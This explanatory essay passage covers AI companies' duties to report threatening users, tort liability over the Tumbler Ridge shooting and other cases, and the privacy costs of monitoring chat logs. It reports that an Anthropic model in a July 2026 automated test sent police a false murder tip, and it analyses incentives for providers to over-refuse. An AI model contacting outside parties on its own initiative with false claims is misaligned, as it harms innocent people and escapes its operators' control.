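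She may also have a constitutional defence. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that the state can't punish someone for a threat unless he was at least reckless, meaning he knew others might take his words as threatening and went ahead anyway. Someone who believes nobody will read her words has no reason to consider how a reader would take them. A prosecutor could answer that Anthropic's privacy policy warns users that the company may pass information to the police, and that she wrote about a new gun the following night. This defence will weaken as more arrests make the news, since fewer users will be able to claim they thought their chats were private.

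### What providers may and must disclose

American law gives providers a good deal of freedom to report threats. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that carry or store messages for the public from disclosing their contents. However, a company may disclose messages to the authorities if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury and that the disclosure can't wait. Congress wrote the Act for services such as email, and the Act may not cover chatbots. If it doesn't, the company's own privacy policy becomes the more important limit on what it can report.

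Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to disclose user information to prevent serious harm to a person or to property, but its report on government requests mentions only danger of death or serious injury. Under the privacy policy's broader wording, Anthropic could report someone who planned to wreck an empty building or, arguably, to destroy a company's data.

Canada's privacy law for businesses also lets a company disclose personal information in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. The company must notify the person it reported in writing, without delay, so someone reported by mistake at least has a chance to object.

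An American provider that learns of child sexual abuse material on its service must report it to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The law does not require the provider to look for such material. Canada has imposed a similar duty since 2011.

A law requiring reports of threats could copy this model but would work less well. An abusive image is usually illegal whoever has it, and software can recognise copies of known images by their fingerprints. New images are becoming easier to detect too. OpenAI and the National Center have developed a classifier that, in early tests, flagged 48 per cent fewer images while finding the same number of abusive ones. By contrast, a sentence about killing a colleague may be a plan, a joke or a line of dialogue, and fingerprint matching cannot distinguish between them.

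Lawmakers would also have to decide whether companies must search for threats. If the duty covered only threats a company already knew about, companies would have a reason not to look, or to adopt systems that hide prompts from their own staff. If it required a search, monitoring everybody's conversations would change from a company policy into a legal obligation. In either case, a company that could be fined for missed threats but not for mistaken reports would report nearly everything. OpenAI's promises to Canada avoid these problems because they are voluntary, which also means the company can change them.

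### The therapist's duty to protect

Psychotherapists faced a similar question half a century earlier. In 1969 a patient at a University of California hospital told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist informed the campus police, who questioned the patient and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and about two months later he killed her.

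Tatiana Tarasoff's parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who concludes, or by the standards of the profession should have concluded, that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that could mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps. The defendants objected that therapists can't reliably predict violence and that patients would stop confiding in them. The court replied that it required only ordinary professional skill, and that confidentiality must give way when other people are in danger. California's legislature later limited therapists' liability to cases in which the patient has made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

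Under that narrower rule, a therapist would have had to act on what Zhou said, because he named his former girlfriend. If the Tumbler Ridge account contained descriptions of gun violence but no particular target, a therapist who heard the same things might have had no duty to act. OpenAI's new criteria are stricter in that they can call for a report even when the user has named nobody.

Providers are worse placed than therapists in some ways and better placed in another. A therapist chooses to treat a limited number of patients, can question them in person and can sometimes have them admitted to hospital. OpenAI's reviewers see text from strangers, which software has picked out from a vast number of conversations. But they have an exact record of what the user wrote, over months if necessary, while a therapist works from notes and memory.

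*Tarasoff* also shows the danger of relying too much on police reports. The psychologist alerted the police in 1969, a step OpenAI failed to take in 2025, but this did not save the victim. Nobody had warned her, whereas the deputies' visit warned Zhou's former girlfriend. OpenAI's published policy provides for calling the police but not for contacting the person in danger, whom OpenAI often could not identify.

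### Missed threats and mistaken reports

The Southport Inquiry received a list of more than 30 attacks or plots in which people had used AI models, with more than 70 deaths in all. Reports to the police by AI providers might not have prevented all of these deaths. One attacker, a 16-year-old in Finland, allegedly got a plan of a school from ChatGPT, which is usually a harmless request. Dupré describes the chats of the man accused of shooting two people dead at Florida State University in 2025. His last prompt before the killings asked how to switch off his gun's safety catch, and ChatGPT reportedly explained. A report to the police would have been too late by then, although his earlier questions about mass violence might have justified one. A refusal would have withheld the instructions immediately, but he might have worked out the catch for himself.

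The inquiry also heard that, in a study by Tech Against Terrorism, ChatGPT refused only 48 per cent of requests for information on launching terrorist attacks, compared with 80 per cent for other models. For OpenAI, refusing such requests more consistently would probably stop more of this misuse than reporting more of the people who make them.

Mistaken reports do less harm than a massacre, but there could be far more of them. Because real plotters are so rare, a looser standard for reporting users to the police would add innocent people much faster than dangerous ones. Armed officers might come to the door of each innocent person reported, and the police would have less time for serious cases. Software also should not decide alone whether to report someone. Freedom Bunker reported that during an automated test in July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip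 about a murder, and that the company took 81 days to notify them.

Providers are nonetheless likely to report more people. Tumbler Ridge made the consequences of missing a threat widely known, while a police visit over a bad joke will seldom make the news.

Steps short of a police report would suit many doubtful cases better. Since July OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it closes their child's account for violence. In April it announced that adults would be able to name a trusted contact, whom it could notify when the user seemed to need support. A relative is more likely than a reviewer to know whether someone owns a gun, and hearing from a relative is much less frightening than a police search. But relatives can be wrong, unwilling to act or, as in Tumbler Ridge, among the victims.

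## Making AI companies pay for harm done with their models

Victims can sue the person who misused the model, but that person may be abroad, unidentified, unable to pay damages or, like the Tumbler Ridge shooter, dead. Victims therefore have reason to sue the provider too, even though it didn't commit the harmful act itself. They usually accuse it of negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care.

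California's rules for dividing damages make a provider an attractive defendant. Suppose a break-in causes $1 million of financial loss and $1 million of distress, and a jury puts 90 per cent of the blame on the thief and 10 per cent on the provider. The provider owes only a tenth of the damages for distress, or $100,000, but the victim can collect the entire financial loss from it. If the thief has no money, the provider pays $1.1 million in total.

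### What the victim has to prove

A negligence claim fails unless the provider owed the victim a duty of care. American courts don't normally require anyone to protect a stranger from somebody else's crime. They make exceptions for certain relationships, such as the one between therapist and patient in *Tarasoff*, and for defendants whose own conduct increased the danger. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station had offered a prize to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to get there first forced another driver off the road, killing him, and California's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station. A provider whose model writes an exploit resembles the radio station, while a provider that only failed to call the police looks more like a bystander, unless a court extends *Tarasoff* to AI companies.

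The provider breaches its duty if it takes less care than a reasonable company would. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. If the precaution is a refusal, B should include what honest users lose. On that reasoning, a provider could defend giving out a list of flaws in some code much more easily than an attack on a list of strangers' computers.

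The victim must also show that the harm would probably not have happened without the breach. If a thief could have got the same exploit from an open-weight model in ten minutes, the provider has a good defence. Finally, the harm must be foreseeable. A third person's crime can relieve a careless defendant of responsibility, but not if the risk of that crime was what made the conduct careless.

Victims can avoid arguing over whether the company was careful enough by claiming that its model is a defective product, because a manufacturer can be liable for a defect however careful it was. In *Garcia*, the judge let such claims proceed insofar as they concerned the chatbot app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

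### When the company already knew

A provider can plausibly claim that it couldn't have foreseen what one user among millions would do, but this is much harder once its software has flagged the user's conversation and its staff have read it. The log then helps to prove that the harm was foreseeable, and the decision to do nothing may be the breach of duty. Monitoring was supposed to make it safer to answer more requests, but a company may prefer not to monitor because doing so can also create evidence for a lawsuit.

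Internet companies faced this problem in the 1990s. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court held that an online service was not liable for a libel it had not reviewed. Four years later, in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, a New York court treated a rival service as a publisher because it screened its users' posts. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, under which an online service is not treated as the publisher of what other people write.

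Volokh argues that Section 230 doesn't protect an AI company from claims over its model's answers, because the model composes them. The protection has limits even for users' own posts. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a woman said the owner of a modelling website had known that two men were using the site to find rape victims and had failed to warn her. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 didn't bar her claim, but didn't decide whether the company had owed her a warning.

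Ignorance is not a complete defence, because a company can be negligent if it should have known about the harm. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about, although few tugs carried one. A court could likewise find a large provider careless for not monitoring when its competitors do. A company can also learn of the harm from a victim. Volokh notes that under libel law, a company that learns its model is spreading a particular falsehood and does nothing may be liable if the model repeats it.

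When a system keeps prompts from the provider's staff, it is less clear what the provider knew. If an alert includes only a category and a severity, the provider can learn that something may be wrong, but not who is in danger. A plaintiff could argue that the provider should have investigated, and the provider could reply that it had promised its customer not to read the content.

Plaintiffs can also use a company's better safeguards as evidence against it. American federal courts don't normally let them use safety improvements made after an injury to prove that the company was careless, since companies might otherwise be afraid to improve. But that rule doesn't cover improvements made before the injury. If OpenAI adopted its newer reporting criteria before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the families could tell a jury that it had a stricter policy in time and didn't apply it to the account it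 had already banned.

### The lawsuits so far

The mother of a 12-year-old girl severely injured in the Tumbler Ridge shooting first sued OpenAI in British Columbia but later dropped the case. On 29 April 2026, lawyers for the victims filed seven suits in a federal court in San Francisco. They explained that Canadian law caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000 and that the parents of a wrongfully killed child often can't recover anything (CityNews, *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California*, 2026).

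The families' law firm, Edelson PC (2026), alleges that OpenAI's safety team concluded that the user posed a credible and specific threat to real people and urged the company's leaders to tell the police, but that the leaders overruled them. Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting* adds the allegation that OpenAI kept quiet because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands". If a court accepts this allegation, the remark will probably hurt OpenAI with a jury, though it describes a real difficulty.

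Thirty more plaintiffs joined the Tumbler Ridge litigation against OpenAI in September, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation.

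The province's government then sued as well, filing in the San Francisco court on 21 September, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. The government and the local school district want compensation, including the cost of a new secondary school, and a court order to prevent a repetition.

The province claims one phone call "could have prevented the tragedy", but a negligence claim requires proof that it probably would have. The police had previously held the shooter under a mental-health law, and the families allege the authorities had once removed guns from her home, according to CBS News' *OpenAI sued by families of school shooting victims in Canada's Tumbler Ridge*. OpenAI can argue that the authorities already knew she could be dangerous and still didn't prevent the attack.

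The claim of aiding and abetting is harder to prove. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected such a claim against social networks that Islamic State had used, because the companies hadn't consciously taken part in the attack. That case applied a federal terrorism law, so it doesn't settle the Canadian claims. The flagged account is evidence of what OpenAI knew, but the plaintiffs must also show that OpenAI helped her. Closing her account did the opposite, so they will have to rely on what ChatGPT told her.

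OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the families' suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia because the witnesses are there and the cases depend on local policing, mental-health care and gun laws (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). OpenAI would also probably pay far less if it lost there. The province replied that the most important evidence, the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records, is in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*).

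On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the chat logs, with narrow redactions that include tactical advice on making weapons. According to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), she said a central issue in the cases is how ChatGPT responded to a user who identified herself as a minor with mental-health problems. She also found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. Her order deals with public access to the evidence and does not decide whether OpenAI is liable.

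Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, aged 83, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusion that she was a threat to him, and describes her as "an innocent third party who never used ChatGPT" (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025). Courthouse News reports that a separate suit also blames ChatGPT for the deaths, and that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss or pause it. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April because the state case wouldn't resolve all the claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). By the estate's account, the danger came from ChatGPT agreeing with a deluded man for months, which a filter for dangerous topics would probably not have blocked.

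The stalking victim behind the April 2026 court order has a stronger claim that OpenAI knew of the danger. She cites both the flag on her former boyfriend's account and her own report of his abuse, which OpenAI allegedly called "extremely serious and troubling" without restricting his account, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. Her complaint, *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), begins with negligent entrustment, which means giving something dangerous to a person one has reason to think will misuse it. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), Florida's Supreme Court held that a shop could be liable on this theory for selling a rifle to a visibly drunk man, who then shot his former girlfriend. Negligent entrustment suits the after-the-fact approach better than a general duty to prevent crime, because it allows a company to serve anyone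 it has no reason to distrust.

| Who sued | Main claims | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge victims and families | Negligence, wrongful death, aiding and abetting, defective product | Judge ordered release of the chat logs in December |
| British Columbia and the school district | Negligence, aiding and abetting, defective product | Province opposed dismissal in November |
| Estate of Suzanne Adams | Wrongful death, defective product | Judge let the related federal suit proceed in April |
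| Jane Doe | Negligent entrustment, negligence, defective product, failure to warn | Judge temporarily suspended the man's accounts in April |

None of these steps settles whether a provider owes a duty to people whom its users harm. Governments may also go beyond claims for damages. Rinkerman (2026) notes that Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and opened a criminal investigation into the company.

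### Why liability may produce more refusals

A provider that has to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, but it doesn't have to pay users whom it wrongly refuses. Suppose an answer is worth $20 to the user, earns the provider ten cents, and has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to $2 million of harm. The expected harm is $2, so people are better off on the whole if the model answers. A provider that had to pay for all the harm would refuse, because it would lose $1.90 on average by answering. With no liability, it would answer even if the expected harm were $200.

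Legal scholars call the first mistake collateral censorship. A company liable for other people's speech suppresses too much of it, because the company gains less from the speech than the speaker or listener does. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to China, whose rules require providers to restrict certain political content. Chinese models refused some requests that merely criticised the government, as well as requests to organise people, although the models could tell the two apart. The theory predicts this, but the paper's comparisons can't show that regulation caused it. A provider in China also has more to fear from the state than a lawsuit.

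A negligence rule should cause less over-refusal than strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was careful. In the $20 example, a court that applied Hand's formula would find that refusing costs more than the harm it prevents, so the provider could let the model answer without being negligent. This works only if courts count the benefit that users outside the courtroom get from the model's answers. A jury will see an injured victim and a transcript of the model's output, but not the users a stricter model would have refused. Defending a case is expensive even for a provider that wins, so providers will probably make their models refuse more than the formula requires.

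Companies can lose customers to less restrictive models, which gives them a reason to refuse less, especially in ordinary work. Few people would cancel a subscription because a chatbot wouldn't discuss past massacres. OpenAI restricted that subject for everyone in October 2026, while the Tumbler Ridge suits were pending. A company worried about damages would have had good reason to make that change, though the timing doesn't prove that the suits caused it.

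### The free-speech objection

A private company may refuse whatever it likes, but a court that awards damages is part of the government. In *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court held that libel damages can violate the First Amendment just as a criminal penalty can. Critics of provider liability can therefore argue that it indirectly restricts lawful information by frightening the company that supplies it. *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) supports this argument. In that case, a federal appeals court held that the publisher of an encyclopedia was not liable to two people who relied on it, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court worried that such liability would discourage authors from sharing ideas.

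The case usually cited in reply is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), in which a hired killer had murdered three people after following a manual called *Hit Man*. Another federal appeals court let the victims' relatives sue the publisher, ruling that aiding a murder isn't protected just because the aid is in writing. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals, and no AI provider is likely to concede that. A general answer about how locks work is much closer to the mushroom book, while step-by-step help for a user who has named his victim is closer to *Hit Man*, except that the provider didn't intend the murder.

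Courts could protect more speech by making a provider liable only for misuse it actually knew about. Honest users would then face fewer refusals, since the provider wouldn't have to fear liability for every ambiguous request. But like a duty to report only known threats, that rule would give a provider a reason not to look for misuse.

The claim that OpenAI should have called the police largely avoids the free-speech objection, because it doesn't penalise OpenAI for any answer ChatGPT gave. Liability on that ground would encourage companies to report too many users to the police instead of refusing too many requests.

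### Weil's proposal for catastrophic risks

Ordinary damages can't make a company take full account of a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil calls a risk uninsurable if the harm would be too large to compensate in practice. He proposes that courts charge companies for that risk in cases where the harm is smaller, by awarding punitive damages on top of compensation. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, but Weil would drop that requirement here.

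A hypothetical company worth $20 billion releases a model that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping someone cause a $1 trillion disaster, so the expected harm is $100 million. Since the company can't lose more than it has, its expected loss from a lawsuit over the disaster is only $2 million. It can ignore the other $98 million of expected harm.

Now suppose the same weakness has a 2 per cent chance of first causing a smaller incident, with $5 million of harm. The punitive award in that case should be

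$98 million ÷ 0.02 = $4.9 billion.

The company then faces an expected punitive award of $98 million before the release. It has reason to spend up to about that much on fixing the weakness, whether by refusing requests, monitoring use or verifying users. Weil would reserve the largest awards for cases where preventing the incident would also have done the most to prevent the catastrophe. A minor fraud wouldn't qualify just because the same model might help make a weapon.

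American constitutional law is a serious obstacle to punitive awards this large. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court wrote that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in the example is 980 times the compensation. An award of nine times the compensation would be $45 million, which would add only $900,000 to the expected cost of releasing the model.

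The court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that hasn't happened. If it put the chance at 1 in 100,000, the award would fall to $490 million. At 1 in 1,000, the award would be $49 billion, which is more than the company owns, and the part it couldn't pay would add no deterrence. Experts on AI risk easily disagree by a factor of 100. The plaintiff would still have to prove that the model caused the smaller incident, which is difficult if the misuser also used search engines and other models.

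Weil's proposal works only if smaller incidents are reasonably likely to come before the disaster and end up in court. A project to make a biological weapon may produce no victims until it succeeds. After a large enough disaster, the victims may be dead and the courts unable to function, so damages could not compensate anyone. The prospect of paying damages therefore has to deter the company before it releases the model. For a risk of that size, the company's cheapest response may well be to have the model refuse, so the proposal is a poor argument for answering more virology requests.

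### Insurance and current law

A company with few assets could ignore the risk of a $4.9 billion award, so Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous systems. Insurers could inspect providers' safeguards and charge careless providers more. This only helps if insurers can observe how careful a provider is, as Shavell warned about compulsory insurance in general. Lawmakers would also have to change some existing rules, since California doesn't let insurers cover punitive damages.

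AI companies may not be able to buy enough insurance at any price. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Insurers have little past data for estimating such losses, and one flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once.

Nuclear power is one precedent for insuring against rare disasters. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of each large American reactor buys private insurance, and all the operators contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident. The two layers now total about $16 billion. Above that, the operators' liability ends and Congress decides what to do. A similar pool would give AI companies a reason to watch one another's safety, but a cap would exclude the largest harms, which are the ones Weil wants companies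 to take into account.

Neither American federal law nor EU product-liability law makes AI developers carry such insurance. Existing law on liability itself is a patchwork:

- California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops a defendant from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously and so caused the harm by itself. Developers can still dispute causation and foreseeability.
- Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since the same month, forbids certain harmful uses of AI. It protects a developer when somebody else misuses its system in a forbidden way, or when it discovers a violation through its own testing and follows a recognised risk-management framework. The protection covers the state's penalties under that act, not a victim's negligence claim.
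- The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A third person's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce the maker's liability, though the victim must still show a defect. A court may presume one if the company fails to hand over relevant evidence.

The EU rule makes it risky to withhold logs, but it may give companies another reason not to create them. Texas law comes closer to solving that problem because it rewards developers for finding their own mistakes. American law already protects providers from most lawsuits over their reports of child sexual abuse material, unless they act maliciously or recklessly. Legislators could extend similar protection to companies that review flagged threats and make reasonable decisions about them. That would reduce the incentive not to look, but a person harmed by a wrong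 decision would have to show that it was also unreasonable.

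## What monitoring costs in privacy and free inquiry

A law that rewards companies for finding misuse gives them a reason to read more of what their users write, though nearly all of it comes from people who have done nothing wrong. Employees may read these conversations, thieves may steal them, and the police may demand them. The company may also find a new use for them, or a reviewer may mistake a short story for a real plan. Some people who expect any of this will stop asking certain questions.

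### Exposure and new uses

Chat logs are unusually intimate. DuckDuckGo's *56% of AI enthusiasts tell chatbots things they keep from other people* reports a June 2026 survey of 1,944 American adults, in which a third of AI users said they tell chatbots things they keep from other people. CyberInsider reports that 43 per cent of parents who use AI had told it something they had never shared with a doctor, therapist, close friend, parent or child, compared with 25 per cent of users without children. DuckDuckGo sells a chatbot service that competes on privacy, so it had an interest in the result.

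Company staff read some of these conversations. Google warns Gemini users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* that companies can keep reviewed chats for up to three years after the user deletes them, and that one provider may keep its safety classifiers' scores for seven years. A score reveals much less than a conversation, but a high score for violence could still harm someone long after the text that explained it has been deleted.

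Outsiders can also gain access to stored logs. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a database open to anyone on the internet. The database held more than a million log entries, some of which contained users' chats.

Companies also find new uses for what they store. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that six leading American developers train their models on what users type, and that some of them offer no way to opt out. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, with personalisation on by default. A safety log need not be used for training or advertising, but a company can change its terms after a user has written something, when it is too late for the user to withhold it.

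### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times and other newspapers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused their request that OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI didn't say it would. On 13 May the judge ordered the company to keep all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted, even if the user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

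According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered free and paid personal accounts, small-team accounts and ordinary API customers. It did not cover large businesses and universities on ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu plans, or API customers with zero data retention. Large institutions could therefore still have their prompts deleted on schedule, but people with personal accounts could not.

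District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it permissible to infer that some people delete chats because they are using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Some probably do, but people also delete chats about an illness or a divorce. If safety reviewers reasoned the same way, they would treat people as suspicious for protecting their privacy.

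OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The company says only a small, audited legal and security team can open this data.

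The newspapers also wanted chats that OpenAI had kept in the normal way. Wang ordered it to hand over 20 million consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, with identifying details removed. The sample excludes deleted and temporary chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. OpenAI offered to search the sample and produce only the relevant conversations, but Wang refused, and Stein affirmed her decision on 5 January 2026. He called users' privacy interests "sincere", according to Mondaq's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, but thought the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting use of the material protected them well enough. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang ordered OpenAI in March to produce another 88 million logs.

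Removing names doesn't always hide the identity of someone who mentions their job, town and illness in one conversation. The users had no part in the dispute between OpenAI and the newspaper, and few of them probably imagined that the newspaper's lawyers might read what they wrote. Only conversations that OpenAI had never stored were entirely safe from disclosure.

### When the police need a warrant

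In the United States, the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the police normally need a judge's warrant for a search. Under the third-party doctrine, however, people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in what they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to the phone numbers a person dialled in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). On a broad reading, the police could examine any chat log without a warrant, because the user gave its contents to the provider.

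The US Supreme Court narrowed the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which concerned records of the phone masts that a suspect's phone had connected to. It held that the police had carried out a search by obtaining a week or more of these records. The records reveal a great deal about someone's life, and nobody really chooses to share them, because a phone creates them just by being on.

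In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a warrant that police obtained after a robbery at a Virginia credit union. It made Google supply data on phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google eventually named three people, including Okello Chatrie. The government argued that two hours of location data was too little to count as a search, and that Chatrie had switched on the tracking feature himself. The Court rejected both arguments by six votes to three, but left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

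Justice Elena Kagan compared the location records to emails, documents and photographs, which users regard as their own even though Google stores them. A chat history fits that description at least as well, and it can reveal what someone fears or intends as well as where he went. But a user writes and sends each prompt deliberately, while his phone records his location without his noticing. The lawyer Fallon points out that Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025) that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected records of their Google searches.

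*Kurtz* came before *Chatrie*, which casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital information, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). As of May, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) had found no federal ruling on chat histories. A court would now probably require a warrant for them, but police and providers can't yet be sure.

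The Stored Communications Act may require the government to get a warrant for AI chat logs. The Act limits what providers may disclose voluntarily and sets out what the government needs to compel disclosure, from a subpoena for some account records to a warrant for the contents of messages. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that prompts and answers are contents. Courts have treated what people type into a search engine or a web form as contents, even though only a computer receives it. She also cites a 2025 warrant application in which a federal agent relied on the Act to ask for ChatGPT records, though she acknowledges that he may have copied the wording from a template. Judge Corley's finding in the Tumbler Ridge litigation that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT counts against this view, but she was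 deciding whether to publish logs, not whether the police could demand them.

If neither the Constitution nor the Act required a warrant, users would depend on company policy. OpenAI demands a warrant or its equivalent before it hands over content. xAI's policy is looser, and a subpoena may be enough.

The agent's 2025 warrant sought to identify a person from a prompt. A suspect in a child-exploitation investigation, known to the authorities only by an online name, had told an undercover investigator that he had asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The warrant ordered OpenAI to identify the account and supply its user's names, internet addresses and session history for that month. The prompt was so odd that it probably matched only one account, but a warrant for everyone who had asked about a particular poison would also identify students and novelists.

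Pfefferkorn fears that such warrants could multiply as warrants for location data did. Google received its first location warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved the location records from its own servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer location warrants.

The Fourth Amendment's warrant requirement restrains only the government, so it doesn't stop a provider from reading conversations on its own initiative and telling the police what it finds. If a law compelled providers to search, courts might treat them as the government's agents and apply the amendment to them. Users may therefore have less constitutional protection against voluntary monitoring than against compulsory monitoring. Police can also sometimes get conversations without the provider. TechSpot describes a Missouri student, accused of damaging 17 parked cars, who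 let officers search his phone, where they found messages he had sent to ChatGPT.

### Asking an AI about one's own case

Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude to outline possible defence arguments. FBI agents who searched his home seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. His lawyers claimed attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential legal advice out of evidence. Judge Rakoff rejected the claim in *United States v. Heppner* (2026), partly because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use it. The judge also reasoned that Heppner couldn't have expected confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy said the company collected prompts and answers, trained Claude on them and might disclose them to others, including government regulators.

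The ruling does not prevent different results in other cases. Rakoff thought privilege might arguably apply if a lawyer had directed the client to use Claude. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) adds that he did not decide how a non-public tool or another provider's privacy policy would affect the answer. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a civil case in Michigan, a federal court protected material that a party without a lawyer had prepared with ChatGPT.

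A provider can have its staff read conversations and report threats only if its policy permits disclosure. Under Rakoff's reasoning about confidentiality, that permission weakens the user's claim to keep the conversation out of court. People who can't afford a lawyer have the most reason to ask a chatbot about their case, so they have the most to lose. Journalists run a similar risk. Navaroli (2026), in *Does AI Have Speech Rights?*, warns that nothing prevents a government from subpoenaing an unpublished story that a reporter has put into a model.

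### Europe's objection to recording everybody

A 2006 EU directive required telephone and internet companies to record who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. The companies had to keep these records for six months to two years so that the police could investigate serious crime. The EU's Court of Justice struck the directive down in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014).

The court accepted that fighting serious crime was a proper aim and that the records could help. But the directive covered practically the entire European population, including people without even a remote link to a crime, and made no exception for those bound by professional secrecy. It didn't adequately limit which officials could see the records, required no prior approval from a court or independent body, and didn't base the storage period on how useful the data was. The judges thought keeping and using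 such records without telling people would probably make them feel constantly watched.

The judgment restricts what legislators may order. A company that keeps logs by choice has to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation instead. The court has also allowed exceptions, such as in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), where it let states order general retention for a limited time when national security faces a serious threat. Even so, most of the court's objections to the directive also apply to AI logs. A 30-day log of every prompt covers much less time than the directive's six-month minimum, but it includes the content that the directive left out. A European law that made providers store everybody's prompts for the police would very likely fail in court.

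### Mistaken suspicion

Wrongful suspicion does the most harm when a case goes beyond the reviewer, as it did for the South Korean man whose flat the police searched. An obvious way to reduce such mistakes is to find out more about each suspect.

In the earlier example of 100 plotters among 100 million users, about 1,000 innocent people were still on the list after review. Their purchases, movements and family circumstances might clear most of them, but the provider would have to investigate the private lives of everyone on the list. In The AZB's *AI Chatbot Crime Confessions Raise Questions Over Privacy and Legal Responsibility*, Matthew Trail, a legal scholar at Goethe University in Germany, questions whether companies should collect more personal data to make such predictions.

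### Whether people fall silent

A chilling effect occurs when fear of being watched or punished makes people avoid lawful speech or inquiry. The best-known evidence of such effects dates from June 2013, when newspapers began to publish documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, about the agency's collection of data from large internet companies.

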